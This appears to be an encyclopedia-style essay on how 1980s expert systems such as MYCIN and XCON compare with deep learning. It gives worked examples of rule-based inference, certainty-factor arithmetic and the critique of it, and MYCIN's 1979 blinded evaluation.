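# Were the expert systems of the 1980s underrated? Symbolic AI, deep learning and how past progress in AI is judged

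## Expert systems, deep learning and what "underrated" can mean

An expert system is a computer program that applies the encoded knowledge of human specialists to a narrow task, such as diagnosing an infection or working out which parts a computer order needs. Expert systems were the best-known commercial product of artificial intelligence (AI) in the 1980s, and companies and governments spent heavily on them. Around 1990, most of the firms that sold them disappeared or moved into other business, and neural networks, a different kind of program, later came to dominate the field. People disagree about how good the earlier work was.

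Expert systems belong to symbolic AI, in which people write down facts, rules and logical statements and the computer manipulates them. This was once the prestigious way to do AI. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, were AI specialists, and all four favoured it, as the historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights rather than written rules, and a training procedure adjusts those weights using examples. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of weights, and it has dominated AI since the 2010s. Large language models, the basis of today's chatbots and agents, are very large networks of this kind, trained mainly on text.

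### One task, done both ways

Suppose a card company wants to catch suspicious payments. To build an expert system, a knowledge engineer interviews the company's experienced fraud staff and turns what they know into production rules, which are IF–THEN statements that draw a conclusion or take an action when their conditions hold. A first attempt might have three:

- IF the amount is more than five times the customer's usual payment AND the customer has never paid in that country, THEN the payment is suspicious.
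- IF the payment is suspicious AND the customer bought a ticket to that country in the past month, THEN approve it.
- IF the payment is suspicious AND the customer bought no such ticket, THEN send it to a human.

A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applies the rules. If a customer who usually spends $60 and has never paid in Portugal makes a $900 payment in Lisbon, the conditions of the first rule hold, and the engine records the payment as suspicious. It finds no ticket, and the third rule sends the payment to a human. This reasoning from known facts to whatever conclusions the rules allow is called forward chaining. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible conclusion, such as "send to a human", looks for a rule that ends there and checks whether the facts support it. Both methods leave a record of the rules used. Knowledge engineers ran their rules on test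 cases, used this record to trace each mistake to the rules behind it, and asked the expert what to change, as Haigh describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024).

A neural network for the same job starts from past payments that the company already knows to be honest or fraudulent. The smallest possible network has one unit. Let *a* be 1 if the amount is over five times the usual, *c* be 1 if the country is new and *t* be 1 if the customer bought a ticket; otherwise each is 0. After training, the unit might compute

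s = 3a + 2.5c − 3t − 4, and then a fraud score p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The Lisbon payment gets s = 1.5 and a score of 0.82. With a ticket it would get s = −1.5 and a score of 0.18. If the company sends every payment above 0.5 to a human, the unit agrees with the three rules on all eight combinations of these facts. But nobody chose the numbers. Training starts from arbitrary weights and corrects them one payment at a time:

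new weight = old weight + η × (y − p) × input,

where y is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest payment, and η sets the size of the step. If a payment that scored 0.18 turns out to be fraud and η is 0.1, the weight on each feature present in that payment rises by about 0.08.

A deep network connects many such units in layers, so later units work on combinations of features that nobody named beforehand, and there is no trail of rules to follow. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that systems trained on large amounts of data cannot explain their reasoning, because their weights have no documented link to particular pieces of knowledge. Three rules can work on the first day if an expert has time to explain them, whereas a network needs a stock of examples. *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (IEEE Spectrum, 2021) reports that most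 applications in the 1990s did not have enough digital data to train one.

Card companies used both expert systems and neural networks. Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson describe the Authorizer's Assistant, an American Express expert system for charges that the main authorization system could not settle. It resolved some itself and passed the rest to a human with advice. Around 1993 Mellon Bank was using a neural network, and its investigators were finding four fraud cases a day, 28 times the previous rate, according to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*. The two programs handled different payments at different companies, so these reports don't show which method was better.

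### From DENDRAL to 2026

Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford started on expert systems in the 1960s with DENDRAL, which proposed structures for chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. MYCIN, for blood infections, followed in the 1970s, and around 1980 the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using XCON to configure its computers. XCON's reported savings helped start a boom, as did American fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state programme to build logic-based computers for expert systems. The US defence research agency DARPA responded to the project in 1983 with its own Strategic Computing Initiative. By the end of the decade the market had collapsed and an AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest, had set in, which Haigh says lasted two decades. Neural networks, meanwhile, were recovering from an earlier decline. They dated back to the perceptron, a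 machine that Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers. Ten years later a network from Bell Labs was reading digits in commercial cheque-processing machines. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, July 2026) describes such models as routinely generating software, translating and answering scientific questions, often with no hand-written rules.

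### Four things a verdict could be about

To call something underrated is to say that its reputation falls short of its merit, and reputation depends on whose opinion is counted and when. Opinion of the perceptron, for example, changed greatly. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. By 1983 a leading AI textbook, by Elaine Rich, dismissed the whole approach in two sentences. Opinion of expert systems changed faster. One participant recalled that during the boom investors were founding companies at a rate of about one a week. Yet Melanie Mitchell, who finished her doctorate in 1990, recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that she was advised to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications. An investor in 1985 may therefore have overrated the same program that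 an employer underrated in 1990.

Merit is harder to define because it could mean at least four things: performance on the task at the time, economic value, lasting influence on computing, and promise as a route to general intelligence.

Performance means how well a program did its job compared with people or with other programs of its day. MYCIN is the usual test case because evaluators compared its advice with that of physicians. Feigenbaum has long argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules can match a capable professional's decisions, a claim that can at least be tested. Impressive demonstrations are a poor substitute for tests. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1971, answered typed questions about a simulated table of blocks, and textbooks reprinted its dialogue for decades. Winograd later said that the dialogue had been carefully scripted and that the program never worked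 reliably, even in its tiny world.

Economic value also has to be divided into value for the buyer and value for the seller. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, reported in the early 1990s that the Authorizer's Assistant did the work of 700 human authorizers and saved American Express tens of millions of dollars. Denny Brown, formerly of the expert-system company Teknowledge, told a similar story at a meeting of the industry's pioneers, whose transcript is the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). GMAC, the finance arm of General Motors, had two people who could spot fraud or mismanagement in car dealers' books, and they could not keep up. While Teknowledge was building a program to help, one dealer's bankruptcy cost GMAC $8 million. The company ran the unfinished program on that dealer's old books, and by Brown's account it found the trouble about a year early. This is a single case, chosen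 afterward and told by the seller, with no count of the honest dealers the program would have flagged. Still, a buyer would care about such a saving, and vendors could do poorly even while their customers saved money. The expert-systems business never grew very large and drew undue attention, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*, a recollection by someone who dealt with the vendors at the time.

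Lasting influence means how much the work shaped later computing, under whatever name. Haigh writes that the basic idea of automating a process with encoded rules became "business logic" in the 1990s. An American Express director told the consultancy BizRules that the original rules of the Authorizer's Assistant, in service since 1988, were still in production. Influence is hard to measure, though, because similar ideas often arise in parallel. AI researchers of the 1970s described the world in hierarchies of types that inherit properties from one another, and programming language designers worked out much the same scheme at about the same time.

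The founders themselves measured progress by general intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that a system for manipulating symbols has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) places this claim at the centre of the symbolic school. In 1960 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The most ambitious attempt to act on the claim was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common sense by hand. According to IEEE Spectrum, Cyc had 24.5 million rules by 2017 and was still nowhere near general intelligence. Success on a narrow task is weak evidence of progress towards that goal. Mitchell recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called it the "first-step fallacy" to treat every such success as progress towards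 general intelligence. But a program can be worth a great deal to a business such as a card company even if it leads nowhere near general intelligence.

The same system can therefore be both underrated and overrated. The Authorizer's Assistant is arguably underrated for its economic value, but anyone who saw it in 1988 as a step towards a thinking machine was overrating it.

### Dead end, oversold, or forgotten success

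The best-known argument that the earlier work was a dead end is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues against writing human knowledge into programs by hand. This always helps at first, he says, but later it stops helping and even holds progress back, and the breakthrough comes from search and learning, general methods that improve as computing gets cheaper. His examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and none is an expert system. The chess example is also hard to use against symbolic AI as a whole. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by massive search. Sutton counts that as a defeat for built-in knowledge, while *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) counts it as a landmark for symbolic AI. Both descriptions fit, since Deep Blue searched through explicit chess positions but owed its strength mostly to computing power.

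*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further and treats the fate of expert systems as proof that rules could hold only the shallowest layer of expertise. The reasoning comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. If so, no amount of interviewing experts would have been enough. Some support comes from the industry itself. In 1987 the head of Fujitsu's laboratories asked Feigenbaum to tell Americans that it was "too hard to get the knowledge". But the veterans at the Computer History Museum meeting also blamed second-rate managers, tools that customers found too complicated, and corporate computing departments that refused to install anything new. Because the commercial collapse had so many possible causes, it cannot by itself confirm that rules could hold only the shallowest layer of expertise.

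Some of those veterans thought the work was sound but badly sold. Brad Allen, of the vendor Inference, said that federal money had given the first companies a badly distorted picture of demand. Haigh, who was also present, had assumed these firms had no real business and was surprised to hear that most had found paying customers and grown to revenues of $10–30 million. But Paul Harmon, who had followed the market as a newsletter writer, said the business model was wrong from the start, because the idea that every company should run several expert systems had not worked out in the decades since.

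Sun offers a reason why rules could have been right for their time. Every program works with a simplified model of the world. When memory and processing were scarce, that model had to be very simple, and explicit reasoning had to make up for what it left out. The three payment rules above use only three facts. If fraud on a certain card happens mostly at four in the morning, no amount of reasoning from those facts can recover the time of a payment. Cheaper computing allowed richer models, which left less for explicit reasoning to do. Sun's argument is conceptual and rests on no measurements, but it would explain how a method could be sensible in 1980 and outclassed later.

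Feigenbaum thinks rule-based work succeeded but went unnoticed because it became part of ordinary information technology. He recalled that at a tutorial in the mid-1980s, people from the database company Oracle said by the afternoon coffee break that they could put the technique inside their own product. The evidence offered at the meeting was thin. A web search had returned 180,000 hits for "business rules", but a phrase count cannot show where the methods came from, and programmers had been writing IF–THEN statements long before expert systems. Expert systems were distinctive in keeping the rules separate from the engine that applies them, and Feigenbaum conceded that business rules often lack the full engine.

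These positions conflict less than their tone suggests. People who call expert systems a "dead end" are mainly judging them as a route to general intelligence, while those who say "oversold" are mainly judging the economics and those who say "forgotten success" the influence. They do disagree about whether the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts was inherent in the method or came from the tools, prices and skills of the 1980s.

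### Researchers, ideas or working systems

Defenders of earlier AI often make a related claim, that much of the field already existed before deep learning. This can mean that the field already had many researchers, many of its ideas, or many working systems, and evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978, when one in eleven of the association's members belonged to it. Haigh uses these numbers to argue that there was no AI winter in the 1970s, although Mitchell and IEEE Spectrum both date the first one to that decade. The numbers show that interest in AI grew, but not how many members did research, since the group's bulletin described part of the community as people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them.

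The case for older ideas is strong, but much of it has little to do with expert systems. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the foundations of language models to the perceptron of 1957, some sixty years before models for the general public. In the 1970s and 1980s, IBM's speech researchers were training statistical models on large collections of text, which IBM did not call AI. These examples support the case for early neural networks and statistics, which the symbolic mainstream of the time largely ignored. Moreover, the transformer dates only from 2017.

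Working systems are the hardest to count, because people disagree about what "working" requires. By 1984 IBM could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, but a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. The Authorizer's Assistant, by contrast, ran around the clock on live transactions. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), the last of Haigh's *Communications of the ACM* columns cited here, describes twentieth-century AI as rarely applied outside the laboratory. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether rules in a bank's payment system still count as AI after the bank stops calling them that.

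## How MYCIN reasoned and how well it performed

MYCIN recommended antibiotics for severe infections. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford later extended it from blood infections to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors treating such patients usually have to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the organism, and the team had found considerable evidence that they often chose badly.

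### One consultation

MYCIN held about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Rule 092, paraphrased here, defined the whole task: IF an organism in the patient requires therapy, AND the program has considered organisms that no culture has shown yet, THEN list the drugs that might work and choose the best. A consultation was an attempt to apply this rule to a new patient, as Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* (1976).

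The program starts with no information on whether any organism requires therapy, so it searches for rules that could determine this. Rule 090 makes therapy necessary if the organism is associated with significant disease. Five other rules help determine whether an organism is significant, and one of them concludes that it probably is if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can work out where a sample came from, so the program asks the doctor. This process, called backward chaining, works from the goal down to facts that only the user can supply.

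MYCIN dropped a rule as soon as one of its conditions failed, so it did not have to ask the doctor about that rule's remaining conditions. It asked the doctor for laboratory data first and used rules if the doctor did not know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, it tried the rules first. The order of questions could seem odd as a result. Physicians were annoyed when basic questions came late, so the designers made every consultation open with a few standard ones.

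The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session from June 1978 about a real Stanford patient, although MYCIN played no part in his treatment. He was 34 and had had neurological symptoms for a day. The laboratory had looked at his spinal fluid under a microscope and seen no organisms, and a culture was still pending. Question 35 was whether he had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the user typed WHY, and the program printed rule 545:

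- IF the infection is meningitis, AND no organisms were visible in the spinal fluid, AND the infection is bacterial, AND the patient has not had neurosurgery, AND the patient is more than ten days old, AND the infection began in hospital,
- THEN there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella* (0.5) and two other bacteria.

The printout marked the first five conditions as already established. When the user typed HOW to find out why the infection counted as bacterial, the program listed seven rules with a number beside each. The same command for the patient's age brought up the user's answer to question 2. Later, at a question about burns, the user typed WHY twice, and the second WHY moved the explanation up a level, to rule 092 and the choice of treatment. After 43 questions, the program listed four bacteria that treatment should cover and recommended ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses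 for a 70-kilogram man. When the user ruled out ampicillin, it recommended gentamicin with penicillin.

These explanations were easy to produce, because the program only had to keep a list of the rules in use and step up or down it, but they were shallow. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book on the project, acknowledges that a rule linking A to B might summarize a chain of medical causes that the program did not contain. The team had assumed that the rules could also teach medical students, but found that they could not, because students needed the missing steps. The rules also contained little common sense. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, once told MYCIN that a male patient's culture came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, and the program accepted it.

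### The arithmetic of certainty

The physicians who supplied the rules used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to". To capture this, the designers gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to 1 (proved). One rule reads: IF the organism is gram-positive AND it is round AND it grows in chains, THEN it is streptococcus, with strength 0.7. Users could qualify their answers too, on a scale of ten. Suppose the doctor is sure of the stain and the shape (1.0 each) but enters "chains" with an 8, which the program stores as 0.8. The conclusion gets the certainty of the weakest condition times the strength of the rule:

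0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

If another rule also points to streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.4, the program combines the two. For supporting certainties *x* and *y* the total is

x + y(1 − x) = 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736.

The new rule closes 40 per cent of the gap between 0.56 and certainty. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, which can never exceed 1. MYCIN treated a condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less as false, mainly to avoid asking the doctor pointless questions.

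The figures for the patient in the typescript fit these formulas. MYCIN concluded with a certainty of 0.98 that his infection was bacterial, and rule 545 gave *E. coli* 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.735, which rounds to 0.74. Rule 557 then raised the figure to 0.93, as it would if that rule also contributed 0.735.

MYCIN needed a different formula when some of the evidence counted against a conclusion, and its original one worked badly. The program combined the supporting and opposing evidence separately, then subtracted the opposition from the support. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring the support to 0.999, but a single contrary rule at 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199, just under the threshold, and the program would drop a well-supported organism. From about 1977 it divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two numbers, which gave 0.199 / 0.2, or more than 0.99, for the same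 evidence.

A more serious weakness is that the formula for supporting rules treats every rule as independent evidence. Suppose two rules each give streptococcus 0.56, but both rest on the same observation in different words. The program arrives at 0.56 + 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.81, although the second rule adds no new evidence. Milder double-counting may have occurred with the patient above. Rule 545 depended on his having caught the infection in hospital, and rule 557 on his very low white blood cell count. People with such low counts are often in hospital already, so the two findings tend to occur together.

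The designers admitted that nothing in the program stopped it from using the same information twice when all the test results were present. They had included overlapping rules on purpose, so that a missing result would not ruin a consultation. Their remedy was to ask rule writers to put related findings into a single rule or to lower the strengths. This required a rule writer to know what the other rules contained, even though a main attraction of the method was supposed to be that each rule could stand alone. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, reprints the team's electronic messages from February 1976, in which Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the system's performance.

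### The case for probability

J. Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital wrote the first thorough critique, *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. Adams (1976) showed that the formula for supporting evidence follows from probability theory if the findings are independent of each other, both among patients in general and among those who have the disease. The formula was therefore not really the alternative to probability theory that its inventors thought it was.

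That condition severely limits the strengths experts can assign. Suppose one patient in eleven has a disease, and an expert gives one finding a strength of 0.7 as evidence for it. If a second finding is independent in the way the formula requires, its strength cannot exceed about 0.04, because anything higher would push the probability of the disease above 1. Experts writing rules one at a time could not see this limit, and they routinely chose much larger numbers.

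Adams also showed that certainty factors could put diseases in the wrong order. In the original theory, the certainty factor for favourable evidence was the rise in a disease's probability as a share of the largest rise possible:

(new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability).

If evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9, its certainty factor is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. If the same evidence raises the probability of another from 0.2 to 0.8, its factor is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The second disease has the higher factor although it is less likely. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that this definition was inconsistent with the formulas the program used to combine evidence.

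Bayesian networks, also known as belief networks, offered a solution. Judea Pearl did much to develop them in the 1980s. A network has a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity directly influences another. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Suppose one patient in five has a streptococcal infection, and a smear looks positive in 80 per cent of those who have it and 10 per cent of those who don't. A positive smear then raises the probability of infection from 0.2 to 0.16 / 0.24, or 0.67. If two notes in the patient's file report the same smear, the network has an arrow from the smear to each note, and the second note doesn't change the probability once the first has been included. A program that treated the notes as two independent smears would calculate a probability of 0.94.

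Shortliffe came to agree with this view, at least in part. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman concluded that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors and are a promising way to build expert systems in practice. Since Shortliffe had invented certainty factors, it seems safe to say the critics were right about the theory.

The designers had earlier defended certainty factors on practical grounds. A node with three yes-or-no influences needs eight probabilities, while a rule needs one number, and the team found that infectious disease experts were unwilling or unable to supply more. That number also had to reflect the danger of missing an organism as well as its likelihood. The rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients, for example, because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. The team accepted that its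 attempt to derive certainty factors from probability theory had been flawed. Shortliffe had outlined five alternative schemes in a January 1976 memo, but the team adopted none, largely because the program was already giving good advice.

An experiment also supported the designers. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested MYCIN on ten meningitis cases, rounding the certainty factors in all its rules to coarser and coarser scales. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended drugs in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases but the drugs in only three. Precise numbers clearly mattered little here, but the team thought this was probably because one drug covers many organisms, which is a fact about antibiotics rather than a merit of the method. Adams likewise suspected that MYCIN's arithmetic caused little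 trouble because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and warned that it would cause more in other fields. The method still became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article.

### The blinded test of 1979

An early evaluation of MYCIN's advice on blood infections gave encouraging results, but the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed with each other about the best treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) designed a better test of the program's advice on meningitis.

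A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The selection had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with at most three viral cases. The researchers summarized each case in detail up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries without modifying the program. They gave the same summaries to five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow in the specialty, a resident and a medical student. All eight could use any reference books and had no time limit. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

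Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on the management of meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. For each case they wrote their own recommendation and rated the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the judges did not know that one set came from a computer.

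| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to at least five judges, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
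| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, with 65 per cent. The five faculty members averaged 55.5 per cent, with scores ranging from 42.5 to 62.5 per cent. They were a strong comparison group, since three of the five would have qualified as judges themselves.

MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The differences among the ten prescribers as a group were statistically significant, but the student's low score must account for some of the spread, and Yu and colleagues do not report a significant difference between MYCIN and the faculty. The safer reading of the ranking is that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists.

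MYCIN's record of missing no pathogens is also less impressive than it looks. Four of the nine human prescribers missed none either, and five of the seven misses came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis, so a perfect score depended heavily on recognising that case. But MYCIN did recognise it, partly because its rules treated a week of headaches and other neurological symptoms as a clue. It also covered the pathogens with few drugs. The doctors who treated the patients missed no pathogens, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough.

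MYCIN's score of 65 per cent was the highest, and much of its shortfall reflects disagreement among the judges. In one case MYCIN recommended penicillin for meningococcal meningitis, as had four of the eight judges. The other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. In two other cases MYCIN failed to win a majority because it recommended penicillin alone and most judges preferred two drugs.

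The main limitation, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that there were only ten cases. The cases were also deliberately hard, so the results do not show how MYCIN would have done on typical patients. People had already examined the patients, decided which findings mattered and written them down clearly. Everyone except the treating doctors worked from these summaries, which makes the comparison fair, but it means that MYCIN was not tested on a large part of a doctor's work. Finally, Victor Yu had himself developed the meningitis rules. The blinding and the outside judges protect well against bias in the ratings, but an evaluation by a separate group would have been more convincing.

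The result is solid within these limits. For one kind of decision in one small area of medicine, it supports Feigenbaum's claim that a few hundred rules can match a professional's decisions.

### Why no ward ever used it

The team had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. It stopped maintaining the program's infectious disease rules in 1978, before the evaluation appeared.

*Major Lessons* gives several reasons why MYCIN was not used in hospitals, few of which concern the quality of its advice. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and most doctors did not want to type. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building, but connecting the machines seemed too expensive for a research project. Doctors could not volunteer an important fact and had to wait for the relevant question. It was quicker to telephone a specialist. The program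 also ran only on a kind of large computer found in computer science laboratories but not on hospital wards, and nobody on the team was keen to rewrite it. It also covered too few diseases to repay its cost.

The project also ran short of money and people. Medical funding agencies wanted finished programs they could send to hospitals, and the team could not convince other agencies that both the medical and the AI research were essential. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the AI research had funding. By 1977 the medical collaborators were leaving. The team had also misjudged its users, because doctors at a teaching hospital either needed less help with antibiotics than other doctors did or did not want it.

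MYCIN's designers later said they had been naive to think that a proven need and good performance would be enough for doctors to adopt it. Their next medical program, ONCOCIN, let doctors enter data on a form like the one they already used, and one experimental version gave advice only when a doctor's own plan was clearly inferior. Doctors did use ONCOCIN, which suggests that some of MYCIN's trouble came from its design and the equipment of the time rather than from the use of rules. MYCIN had next to no economic value, but the team removed its medical rules and reused its inference engine for other subjects under the name EMYCIN, an early example of an expert-system shell.

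### Programs for the whole of internal medicine

At the University of Pittsburgh, Harry Pople, Jack Myers and Randolph Miller tried to build a program that could diagnose diseases across internal medicine. Their program, INTERNIST-1, described more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 symptoms, signs and test results, and compiling this information took 15 person-years. It scored each disease by adding points for findings the disease would explain and subtracting points for findings it would not explain and for expected findings that were absent. To distinguish rival diagnoses from diseases that might coexist, the program checked whether two diseases together explained more of the findings than one of them alone.

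Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic exercises. The program performed about as well as the hospital doctors who had cared for the patients, but worse than the experts the hospital had invited to discuss the cases. Such cases are much harder than everyday practice, so the result was respectable, but it fell short of what MYCIN had achieved in its narrower field. The developers judged INTERNIST-1 too unreliable for clinical use. It sometimes attributed findings to the wrong cause, and it could not explain its reasoning.

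Five years later, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an article in the same journal, observed that few programs, if any, were acting as consultants to physicians. Commercial products did reach the market, and *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared Iliad, Meditel, QMR and DXplain, which researchers have since tested against language models. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases from real patients. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71 per cent, depending on the program. On average, only 19 to 37 per cent of the diagnoses the programs suggested were relevant to the case, and the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable.

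These percentages are not comparable with MYCIN's 65 per cent, because MYCIN had to recommend a treatment that specialists would accept, while these programs produced ranked lists of possible diagnoses. But the broader programs had to tell far more diseases apart. With meningitis already established, MYCIN only had to decide which organisms to cover, and a drug that covered several of them could make up for an uncertain diagnosis. A general diagnostic program could not compensate for uncertainty in this way.

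They did have some value as prompts. For each case, every program suggested about two diagnoses that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest. *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994), the journal's accompanying editorial, gave the field a C.

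## How XCON configured computers and what it cost to maintain

XCON went into regular use at DEC in January 1980 and was still in service in 1989, whereas MYCIN was never used on a hospital ward. XCON turned a customer's order into a plan that technicians could build from. DEC let customers choose from many options, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Technical editors in DEC's assembly plants had to check that each order was complete, add whatever was missing, decide where each of about 90 components would go and draw diagrams for the technicians.

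DEC had already tried several times to automate configuration with ordinary software and failed, according to *The Formative Years* (1981) by John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. In December 1978 McDermott started work on the program that he called R1 and DEC called XCON. At first it handled only one model, the VAX-11/780, but even that had about 420 possible components. A configurer needed to know about eight facts about each, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could support, or more than 3,300 facts in all. XCON kept these in a database, and its rules held knowledge about how components fitted together, much of which nobody had written down before.

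Some of this knowledge was very specific. Circuit boards went into frames called backplanes, and a box had room for five small backplanes. A large backplane could usually replace two small ones, but not the second and third, because those two drew their power from different regulators. *R1*, McDermott's 1980 technical report on the program, counts 480 rules extracted from DEC's experts. 96 of them determined when to start a subtask, and the other 384 extended a partly finished configuration.

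### A small order, step by step

XCON worked by forward chaining. Its working memory held the order, the configuration so far and the current subtask. On each cycle, the inference engine found every rule whose conditions matched working memory, chose one and carried out its action. That changed working memory, so different rules might match on the next cycle.

Suppose a customer orders a VAX with ten disk drives. The order includes one drive adaptor, which connects disk drives to the processor, and two general adaptors for slower devices. Four simplified rules, based on limits that McDermott describes, are enough to complete this part of the order:

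- Add-adaptor: IF the subtask is checking adaptors AND there are more than eight drives for each drive adaptor, THEN add a drive adaptor.
- Add-cabinet: IF the subtask is checking adaptors AND there are more than three adaptors of all kinds AND there is no expansion cabinet, THEN add an expansion cabinet.
- Move-on: IF the subtask is checking adaptors, THEN change the subtask to attaching drives.
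- Attach-drive: IF the subtask is attaching drives AND a drive is unattached AND a drive adaptor has fewer than eight drives, THEN attach the drive to that adaptor.

| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule fired | Change in working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add-adaptor, Move-on | Add-adaptor | Two drive adaptors, so four adaptors in all |
| 2 | Add-cabinet, Move-on | Add-cabinet | One expansion cabinet |
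| 3 | Move-on | Move-on | The subtask is now attaching drives |
| 4 to 13 | Attach-drive | Attach-drive | One more drive attached on each cycle |

After cycle 13 no rule matches, and this part of the job is finished. The customer needs an extra adaptor and an extra cabinet that were not on the order.

On cycle 1 the engine has to choose between two rules. Move-on matches only the fact about the subtask, while Add-adaptor matches that fact and others about the drives. When one rule uses all the facts that another uses and more, the engine picks the more specific rule, on the assumption that it suits the situation better. Move-on therefore runs only when the program has nothing else to do in that subtask. On cycle 4, Attach-drive matches in 20 ways, since any of ten drives could go on either of two adaptors, and it makes no difference which the engine picks.

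The real rules were longer. One of them, PUT-UB-MODULE-6, had eight conditions, and its only action was to start a subtask that checked whether a cabinet had enough panel space for a board that connected terminals.

### Why XCON hardly needed to search

McDermott expected XCON to work like a chess program, which tries a move and takes it back if the consequences are bad. Some rules would propose a next step, and others would reject the bad proposals. Configuring a computer typically took about 1,000 steps with an average of three options at each, or roughly 10^477 different paths. A program that often had to back up and try again could easily have got lost among them.

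XCON almost never had to undo anything, because if it dealt with components in the right order, it could settle each one for good before going on to the next. In the example above, it checks the number of adaptors before it attaches any drives, so it can't run out of places to attach them. The task was also easier because DEC needed a configuration that worked, not the best possible one, and because the customer's order supplied most of the facts at the start, whereas MYCIN had to ask for them.

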